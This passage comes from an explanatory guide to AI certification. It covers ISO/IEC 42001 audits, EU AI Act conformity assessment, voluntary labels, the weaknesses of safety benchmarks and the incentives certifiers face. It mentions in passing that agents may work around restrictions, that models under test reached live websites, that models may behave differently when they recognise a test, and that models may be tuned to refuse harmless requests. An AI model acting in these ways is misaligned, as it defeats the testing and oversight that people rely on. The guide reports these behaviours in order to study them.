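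That defence has limits, because if a clean record and a list of faults both show that a management system works, nothing could ever count against the certificate. A long delay in noticing a fault should count against it, such as the two months that a false murder tip went unnoticed, and so should a fault that comes back after the company has reported fixing it.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be competent to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system. At their next visit, Schellman's auditors could ask who had assessed the risk of letting models under test reach live websites, and why nobody reported the problem sooner. But if the certificate covers only commercial products, internal evaluations may be outside its scope, and the incidents would be very weak evidence for or against the certificate.

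### Conformity assessment and the CE marking

The CE marking on products such as toys and kettles is the maker's declaration that the product meets the EU laws that require the marking. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the marking to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

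*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for a system to become high-risk. It may serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, hiring, education or law enforcement, unless its role is so limited that it poses no significant risk. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, for which another EU law requires an outside check, as with many medical devices. Annex III probably doesn't cover the hospital's note-summarising program. The program would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside check, which depends largely on the purpose the vendor declares. Otherwise, the vendor doesn't need a conformity assessment under the Act.

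Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems through "internal control" for every Annex III purpose except biometrics, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Under this procedure, set out in Annex VI, a provider confirms that its quality-management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and checks that it designs and monitors the system as the documentation describes. A company could then sell a program that ranks job applicants without an outside examination, after signing an EU declaration of conformity, entering the program in an EU database and affixing the CE marking. *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, on compliance-kit-ejs.pages.dev, lists these steps for a recruiting tool.

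Biometric systems sometimes need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Whether they need it depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to turn the law's broad requirements into technical ones. *EU AI Act conformity assessment* explains that once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. A biometrics provider that fully applies harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue instead, may assess its own system. If it does not, or if none exist, a notified body must examine its quality-management system and technical documentation under Annex VII.

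The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. If a standard on accuracy did not cover differences between groups of people, a provider that conformed to it would not be presumed to have dealt with bias. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the presumption by itself, because the EU must first adopt and publish a standard for this purpose.

For AI in products, the provider follows the procedure in the law covering that product and adds the AI Act's requirements. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, object because this makes the AI Act's risk classes depend on product laws, which they think take too little account of risks specific to AI. They also doubt that all the procedures in those laws suit AI systems.

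It can look odd that an outside body may have to examine an AI safety component in a lift, while a program that ranks job applicants or helps the police needs only its maker's approval. The arguments for self-assessment are that EU product law has long relied on it, the provider remains legally responsible, and authorities can investigate a product already on sale. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, notes that the Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III purposes when a provider hasn't applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Until it does, a buyer can check whether a notified body took part by looking for its identification number, which must follow the CE marking if it did.

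A self-assessment does not expire, but a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five years for a system covered by EU product legislation. A substantial modification requires a new assessment whether the system was self-assessed or certified. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not require one.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications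 regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date for Annex III systems. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blame the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national bodies for conformity assessment, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

In December 2026, a CE marking on an AI product normally indicates compliance with laws other than the AI Act, such as those on toys or medical devices. A talking toy with a language model may carry a valid CE marking even though nobody has assessed the model against the AI Act. A seller who presents that marking as proof of trustworthy AI is either mistaken or misleading buyers.

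The amendment also reduces what the Act will cover once its duties apply. AI for convenience, user assistance or performance no longer counts as a safety component on that ground alone. Machinery moves to the group of products that sectoral law governs, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Vehicles were already in that group, and no AI Act conformity assessment applies to them.

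### Certifying one system: the CertX scheme

Few certification schemes explain in public how they would test an AI system. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes one that does, developed by the Swiss certification company CertX with academic researchers. Its requirements come from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. One of its two test cases was a program that classifies skin lesions from images. The explanation below uses this program as its example, with invented details.

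First, the applicant classifies its system as minimal, limited or high risk under the AI Act, and the certifier checks the classification. Higher-risk systems get a stricter evaluation. The applicant then describes the program's role and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it can work safely. For the skin program, the domain might be sharp photographs of adult skin taken with a clinic's camera.

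Testers divide possible inputs according to that domain. Regular cases contain small disturbances that the maker expects, such as slightly dim lighting. Robustness cases contain larger ones, such as heavy glare or an image deliberately altered to cause a wrong result. Out-of-domain cases, such as a photograph of a tattoo, should not reach the program at all. Testers check whether the program detects the error or confidently diagnoses a tumour.

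The certifier also considers how autonomous the program is. The program may only advise a doctor who makes every decision, need a doctor's confirmation for some actions, run almost alone under a doctor's supervision, or run with no human involvement. The applicant has to show that people can still monitor and control the program and decide for themselves.

The scheme sets objectives for each topic and lists "means of compliance" under each objective. Some of these require a process or a document, and others require a technical test. The current version contains 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. One objective requires the applicant to define how it will measure performance. To comply, the applicant must choose and justify suitable metrics and state the results it expects on its training, validation and test data. At least for this objective, the applicant sets its own target, much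 as under ISO/IEC 42001, so a reader would need to see the target to know whether a pass is impressive.

The scheme differs most from a management-system audit in its technical tests. Forster and colleagues assembled 95 methods for examining a model and selected 50 for trials, partly because these were cheaper or faster to run. They also built software that retrains and re-evaluates the model whenever somebody changes its code or data. A developer could use this to catch a bad update the same day, which isn't possible with a yearly audit visit, and a certifier could use it to test a client's model.

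The coverage is uneven, however. Human oversight has 62 objectives, cybersecurity 5 and safety 2. The missing topics matter more than these counts, which don't measure how demanding each objective is. The developers have not yet added fairness or data privacy. They started with reliability and transparency because these were easier to automate, and they point out that no fairness metric is generally accepted. They also say that large language models will need new requirements and methods. Both gaps affect the hospital's program, because it is a language model and it fails one group of patients far more often than others.

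Both test cases involved images, one of skin lesions and the other of vehicles on construction sites. Forster and colleagues say the cases demonstrate that the scheme is effective, but the cases show only that the procedure can be run on real systems. Testing whether it can distinguish good systems from bad ones would require putting known bad systems through it and counting how many passed.

### Voluntary labels

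Many other labels exist, and it is rarely clear from their names whether the holder had to pass anything. Singapore's AI Verify, for example, has no pass mark. It is a testing framework with free software, developed by the government, that a company can use to check its own system against principles such as fairness, robustness and transparency. The company gets a report that it can show to customers. Singapore's authorities state that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe.

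VDE SPEC 90012, which VDE published in 2022, grades an AI product from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, much like the EU's energy label for refrigerators. Each grade is based on observable evidence. The specification sets no minimum, so a product could carry a valid label with a G for fairness. A hospital manager would still learn more from that G than from a seal marked "trustworthy", and because the grades are separate, a seller can't hide poor fairness behind excellent privacy. But a maker may grade its own product, so the manager should find out who awarded the grades.

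IEEE, the international engineers' association, covers similar topics in its CertifAIEd programme. Forster and colleagues summarise these as the transparency, accountability, bias and privacy of AI-related processes. An IEEE-authorised assessor examines the applicant's evidence, so the mark is based on more than the maker's word. It doesn't guarantee a particular level of accuracy, however, and a buyer of the note-summarising program would want to know which topics the assessor examined.

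In South Korea, the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing organisation, certifies the trustworthiness of AI products and services. Certification is voluntary, but under the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies should try to obtain it before supplying high-impact AI. Buyers may come to expect a certificate.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as sending email or using websites. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that links certification to insurance, launched it in 2025. An auditor reviews the applicant's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data or take harmful actions. A certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every quarter. Of the schemes here, AIUC-1 comes closest to testing for the kind of behaviour that Anthropic reported in October 2026.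 The quarterly tests could reveal that an agent tends to work around restrictions, if the testers happen to create a situation in which it does so.

The media industry's Ethical AI Certification covers publishers that use AI. The Alliance for Audited Media, which has long verified publishers' circulation figures for advertisers, examines how a publisher governs that use, for example whether editors review the output and tell readers about it. A certified newspaper could still print an AI-written error, but the certificate is evidence that it has rules for preventing and disclosing such errors and that someone outside the newsroom has looked at those rules.

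### What a reader can conclude from each type

The conclusions in this table assume that the mark is genuine, current and applied to something within its scope.

| Type | Object examined | Assessor | Duration | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | Outside certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | In the sample that auditors saw, the organisation met the standard and followed its own procedures |
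| CE marking under the AI Act, internal control | A high-risk AI system and its maker's quality management | The maker | No expiry; new assessment after a substantial modification | The maker declares that the system complies and is legally answerable for that |
| CE marking under the AI Act, Annex VII | The maker's quality management and the system's technical documentation | Notified body | Up to four years for Annex III systems | An outside body also found that they met the Act's requirements |
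| CertX scheme | One AI system, from concept to operation | CertX | Forster and colleagues give no fixed period | The system met the scheme's objectives, which do not yet cover fairness or privacy |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | AI-related processes, on the topics the assessment covers | Assessor authorised by IEEE | See the certificate | An assessor accepted the evidence on those topics |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | An AI product, on five values | The maker or an outside body | See the label | The product earned the grades shown, which may be low |
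| AI Verify | One AI system | Usually its developer | Applies to the version tested | The system produced the results in the report; there is no pass mark |
| South Korea's certification | An AI product or service | Telecommunications Technology Association | See the certificate | The product or service met the association's criteria |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its maker's safeguards | Outside auditor and testers | One year, with tests at least quarterly | The safeguards met the standard, and the agent did well enough in the latest tests |
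| Ethical AI Certification for media | A publisher's rules and practices for using AI | Alliance for Audited Media | See the certificate | The publisher has rules that an outsider has examined |

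## Why a system can pass its tests and still be unsafe

AIUC-1 and the CertX scheme include tests of the AI system itself, which is closer to what most buyers want than a review of procedures. But a test can measure the wrong thing or cover too few cases. A developer can also raise the system's score without making it safer, and the system may change after testing.

### What a safety test measures

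Suppose the vendor of the hospital's note-summarising program scores each summary by how closely it resembles a doctor's. A summary that matches the doctor's except for a missing line about penicillin would get a high score. The test may measure resemblance very well, but the hospital manager wanted to know whether the program was safe.

Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, an idea they developed for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. With a team of 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct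 validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The most convincing evidence would be that systems with better scores do less harm in use. Showing this would require outcome studies rather than more benchmarks.

Another problem with safety benchmarks is that a more capable model may score higher on them even if nobody has worked on its safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using a statistical method called principal component analysis, they combined these into one capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.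 A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means the rankings are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday right and wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
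| CrowS-Pairs | It shows few American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

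A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If bigger models omit fewer allergies, patients are safer whether or not a safety team deserves the credit. But the correlation makes a good score weaker evidence that the developer has worked on safety. The table also shows why one safety score can't stand in for another. More capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing but more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a certificate based on ETHICS would be evidence of what a model knows about morality, not of how it behaves.

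Later research partly confirms these findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to each other. The exceptions were benchmarks of refusal, which test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and of over-refusal, which test whether it also turns down harmless ones.

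The two studies differ somewhat on bias. Ren and colleagues thought bias benchmarks were mostly not prone to safetywashing, except for part of a well-known one called BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be sexist or just bad at reading. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model.

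The scoring method can also affect how strongly a benchmark correlates with capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) scored the same model answers in two ways on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and judge whether each record is unsafe. The correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when they averaged a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how many safe records it correctly identified.

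Changing the scoring method can alter the headline result even more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, gave 13 open models the questions from five benchmarks, then applied every benchmark's scoring method to every set of answers. On the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, 97% of the answers were unsafe by its own method, but only about 12% of the same answers were unsafe by JailbreakBench's. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench counts only answers with specific harmful details. Either definition might suit some purpose, but a buyer who sees "12% unsafe" on a certificate needs to know which one the tester used.

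These benchmarks measure several different qualities, not just one called safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found at least three qualities: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. A single quality explained only 47% of the variation between models, while all three explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. If a certifier averages such benchmarks, a developer can raise the average by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

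### How much a clean record proves

Now suppose that the test is the right one, and that the note-summarising program gets through 300 records without omitting an allergy. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through one record without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n records is (1 − p)^n. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

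(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures is about 3/n. After 300 such tests the bound is 1%, so the program could still omit allergies from up to 10,000 of a million summaries. It may be far better than that, but 300 tests can't show it. To support a claim of less than 1 failure in 100,000, the vendor would need about 300,000 tests with no failures.

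The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 30 of the 300 records belong to patients who used an interpreter, the bound for those patients is about 10%.

A bound on the failure rate calculated from test results assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. A hostile user looks for the inputs that cause failures, so a bound based on ordinary records is a poor guide to how the system will handle deliberate attacks. Testers often can't use real conditions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 34 of 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning that the agent acts in an isolated environment. Sandboxing is a sensible precaution, but even a very long run without failures in a sandbox doesn't bound the failure rate outside it.

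Benchmark developers seldom report this kind of uncertainty. Only 16% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates, typically without a margin of error. They also found that 81% covered only risks the developers had defined in advance, so a good score on those benchmarks gives no information about failures nobody thought of.

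Yu and colleagues also propose weighting each test result by how common the danger is in real use. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 95% of those involving hate. These rates look similar, but users make hateful requests more often, and the weighted estimates are about 10 harmful answers per million queries for self-harm and about 70 for hate. These estimates are rough because real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the ones in the test.

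A test also samples too little if it asks each question only once, because a language model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 out of 16.

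The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 on the stricter measure.

Still, 86% is higher than we would expect if the top five models' errors had been scattered at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then have got all 16 answers right in only about 61% of the groups (0.97^16). Their errors must have been concentrated on certain questions. In a hospital, most patients would never be affected by errors like these, but a patient with an awkward record might have the same allergy left out at every visit.

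The 86% figure is also not an estimate of everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try, and the researchers did not test whether people were consistent. Certifiers should run each test record several times and in slightly different wordings, and report how often every run succeeded.

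### When the maker aims at the test

A test result is most informative when nobody has tried to influence it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Systems that score high are normally good, but once money depends on the score, developers look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not be improving the system.

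An unsafe program can pass its tests without anyone cheating. Suppose the vendor's engineers produce 20 versions of the program, test each on 300 fresh records and submit any version that makes no errors. If every version omits 1 allergy in 100, each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 63%. The engineers may believe they have found a better version. A certifier who sees only the passing result and applies the rule of three to it will be misled.

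Some scoring rules can reward a system that exercises no judgment. About 53% of the records in the R-Judge benchmark are unsafe, and its main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1. That beats five of the 21 models they compared, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. A developer who optimised for F1 could therefore end up with a system that labels every record unsafe.

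*Fairwashing* (2019), by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, describes how a company can also manipulate the explanation of its system without changing the system. Suppose a bank uses a complicated model that unfairly favours one group of applicants, and a regulator asks for an explanation. Many simple sets of rules would reproduce most of the model's decisions about equally well, so the bank can search for one that looks fair and present it as the reason for the decisions. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a rejected applicant who would have got the loan if she had belonged to another group. The bank tells her instead that she would have got it with twice the income, so she never learns that she has grounds for a complaint.

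Checking such an explanation on more applicants may not reveal that it is misleading. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that these explanations could also account for later decisions about other people, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice. An auditor with access to the bank's model can do better by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group and comparing the decisions. This tests the model itself, but it would miss discrimination through something related to group, such as a postcode.

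Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product built to pass its test. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the cheating public in September 2015. Software in the cars detected an official test from signs such as steering wheel position, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, and stricter limits in the same laboratory would not have exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

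As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, a language model may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

### When the system changes and the certificate doesn't

The vendor of the note-summarising program may rent its model from another company, which can change the model without telling the vendor. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a hosting company can compress a model to make it cheaper to run, switch to different serving software or send requests to another provider, all under the same model name. In a change it announced openly, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their evaluation, so they had to leave the older model out. A certificate for a product built on Gemini 3.5 Flash would have applied to a model that the product no longer used.

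Test scores can change considerably between minor versions of a model. On the measure that requires 16 correct answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%, so a certificate based on the older version would have understated the newer one's performance. Scores can also depend on a model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% at its highest level of reasoning effort and 35% at a low one. A vendor that lowers the setting to save money still uses the certified model, but the test result no longer reflects the performance its customers get.

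New tools can make a tolerable error dangerous. While the program only writes summaries, a doctor who knows the patient may notice that the penicillin allergy is missing. If the vendor then lets the program order medicines, the same omission could lead directly to a prescription. The program may be as accurate as before, but the old test didn't cover what happens after an omission. The incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026 likewise required a model with access to live websites.

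An unchanged program can become less safe when its users change. The note-summarising program met its target of omitting fewer than 1% of allergies when 10% of patients used an interpreter. At a hospital where 40% do, it would omit 1.9% and miss the target, even though its certificate may not have expired.

### Keeping a result current

Certifiers can respond in several ways, each of which deals with only some of these problems. One is to keep the test secret so that developers can't train a model on the answers. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back the other 432. But a held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a vendor that learns its score each time can keep submitting versions until one passes. The certifier should limit the number of attempts and report all of them. The questions may also leak, since a certifier that tests a hosted model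 has to send them to the company that hosts it. Secrecy also doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, such as how closely summaries resemble a doctor's.

Monitoring systems in use would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. For the note-summarising program, nurses could compare a random sample of real summaries with the full records every month. If they checked 3,000 and found no omissions, the upper bound on the omission rate for that month would be 0.1%, and it would apply to real patients instead of test cases. Waiting for complaints is not enough, because a doctor can't tell from a summary that an allergy is missing. But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it.

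Expiry dates force someone to look at a system again, but they are a poor guide to when it has changed. A certificate would be better if it named the model version, settings, tools and intended use, and lapsed when any of them changed materially or on a fixed date, whichever came first. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes standards for how academic studies report model versions and the methods used to draw out a model's abilities, and certificates need similar standards.

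If every change voided the certificate, though, a vendor might put off a security fix to avoid paying for a new assessment. Cheap re-tests could help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They chose each question based on the previous answers and could estimate a model's score on several benchmarks from about ten questions, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. With 40 questions, they could tell apart the models in 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs they compared. They also compared 16 online services' answers to 500 questions each with earlier records, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

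A certifier could run such a test every week and order a full assessment when the answers shift. But the short test only shows whether a model still behaves much as it did before. By the rule of three, 40 clean answers are compatible with a failure rate above 7%, so the short test can't replace the original assessment. The researchers also did not try their methods on a model trained to evade them. And if the first assessment missed the patients who use interpreters, a weekly check that finds no change will miss them too.

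## How the certifier's incentives affect the result

A vendor will find a certifier a nuisance if it limits attempts at a test, reports the failed ones and withdraws the certificate when the model changes. Yet in most schemes the vendor chooses the certifier and pays its fees. The hospital manager, who relies on the result, has no say in either decision.

### When the client is the customer

Suppose a certifier makes a profit of 10,000 a year from the vendor of the note-summarising program and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. If it refuses the certificate and the vendor goes elsewhere, it loses 100,000. If it passes the program despite the missed allergies, it risks a scandal that would cost it 3 million. With a 2% chance of exposure, the expected cost is 60,000, so the certifier does better by passing the program. With a 5% chance, the expected cost rises to 150,000, which is more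 than the contract is worth. A certifier's reputation therefore protects buyers only when somebody is fairly likely to discover that it has certified something that doesn't meet the standard. In this case discovery is unlikely, because doctors can't tell from a summary that an allergy is missing.

Few certifiers would deliberately calculate what they gain from leniency, but an auditor who has visited the same client for years and expects to return may give it the benefit of the doubt. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Factories that pay may differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

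A vendor can also shop around until a bad program is certified, even if every certifier is honest. If each of three certifiers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing the program, a vendor that tries them in turn has about a 49% chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.8³). Buyers see the certificate but not any earlier rejections.

Certifiers that compete for customers may also become more lenient on purpose. For *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The garages' customers were the drivers, who wanted a pass, rather than the people who would breathe the fumes.

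A certifier that also sells advice has another conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position risks losing the larger fee if it criticises the client, and may have to criticise its own advice. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 likewise forbids certification bodies to offer consultancy on management systems. But a firm that sells its own seal without accreditation doesn't have to follow that rule.

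The evidence that selling advice to clients corrupts audits is weaker than the Enron case suggests. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial trouble and found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to warn that a client might fail. Banning auditors from selling such services to the companies they audit may still be a sensible precaution, but who chooses and pays the auditor probably matters more.

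### How little an honest certifier may disclose

Even a certifier that never lies and has a perfect test may tell buyers very little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed why in "Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries" (1999). In his model, a single certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose. Sellers, who know how good their products are, decide whether to pay. The certifier tests the products of those who pay and discloses what its rule requires. Buyers then pay what they expect the product to be worth.

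Suppose there are five note-summarising programs, which cost nothing to produce. One does so much harm that it is worth −40 to a hospital, and the others are worth 20, 40, 60 and 80. Hospitals can't tell them apart without a certificate. The certifier could choose any of these rules:

| What the certifier discloses | Vendors that pay | Highest fee they will pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
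| Nothing, because every program passes | 5 | 32 | 160 |
| Whether the program is worth at least 0 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Whether the program is worth at least 40 | 3 | 60 | 180 |
| The program's exact value | 3 | 40 | 120 |

The certifier earns most by disclosing only that a program isn't harmful. The four programs that pass are worth 50 on average, so hospitals pay 50 for any of them, and the certifier can charge that much. The vendor of the best program, which is worth 80, keeps nothing, but it has no better option because hospitals would assume that an uncertified program was the harmful one.

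This kind of certificate is useful because it keeps the harmful program off the market. The certifier would lose money by lowering its standard to let that program through. But hospitals can't tell the program worth 20 from the one worth 80, and a vendor has no reason to improve a program that already passes.

Lizzeri's result depends on strong assumptions. The certifier has no competitors, its tests are free and perfect, and it can commit to its rule. Buyers have no other information, and sellers can't change the quality of their products. AI certification meets few of these conditions. The vendor in the running example doesn't even know that its program fails patients who use interpreters. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This doesn't contradict what happened in New York's garages, because the garages could misreport what they found and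 the certifiers in his model cannot.

In the model, a certifier has a commercial reason to prefer a plain pass to a detailed grade. This doesn't prove that any AI certifier has that motive, since a plain pass is also easier to explain. But a buyer who can get the underlying results should ask for them.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe began certifying websites' privacy practices in the 1990s. It renamed itself TrustArc in 2017 and sells the responsible-AI seal that the hospital manager saw on a vendor's website. Benjamin Edelman, then a doctoral student at Harvard, tested the older privacy seal in "Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications" (2006). He compared certified and uncertified sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software automatically visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their emails to check for spyware and spam.

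By this measure, TRUSTe-certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites (5.4% compared with 2.5%). This was probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, like the makers of bad products in Akerlof's market, and the requirements were too lax to keep them out, rather than because the seal made any site worse.

TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor also examined different things. TRUSTe mainly checked a site's privacy policy and whether the site followed it, and that policy could openly allow the site to share visitors' addresses with advertisers. Most certified sites were fine by either measure, but on average the seal did not indicate a safer site.

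Edelman found a better outcome for BBBOnLine, a stricter and smaller privacy seal programme run by the Better Business Bureau. Sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than the rest. His figures are twenty years old and are not evidence about TrustArc's current AI seal.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe, whose website told consumers that it recertified every company each year. According to the FTC's complaint, TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due, and because it settled, no court tested the charges.

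TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or at most $200 for each missed review. The lapses lasted six years, perhaps because clients kept their seals without the trouble of a review and so had little reason to complain, while visitors to their sites couldn't tell that a review had been missed.

### PIP breast implants

The certification of physical products has the same problem, sometimes with worse consequences. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which had certified its design file and quality system since 1997. TÜV Rheinland usually announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the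 fraud in 2010.

Courts have disagreed about how far TÜV Rheinland was to blame. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed a patient's claim. But in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent, partly because PIP's purchasing records could have shown that PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved gel.

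None of these courts found that TÜV Rheinland had been lenient to keep a client. PIP lied, and a strict auditor might also have missed the fraud. But a certifier that competes for clients is unlikely to impose surprise visits when the law doesn't require them. EU medical device law now requires them at least once every five years.

### The allegations against Delve

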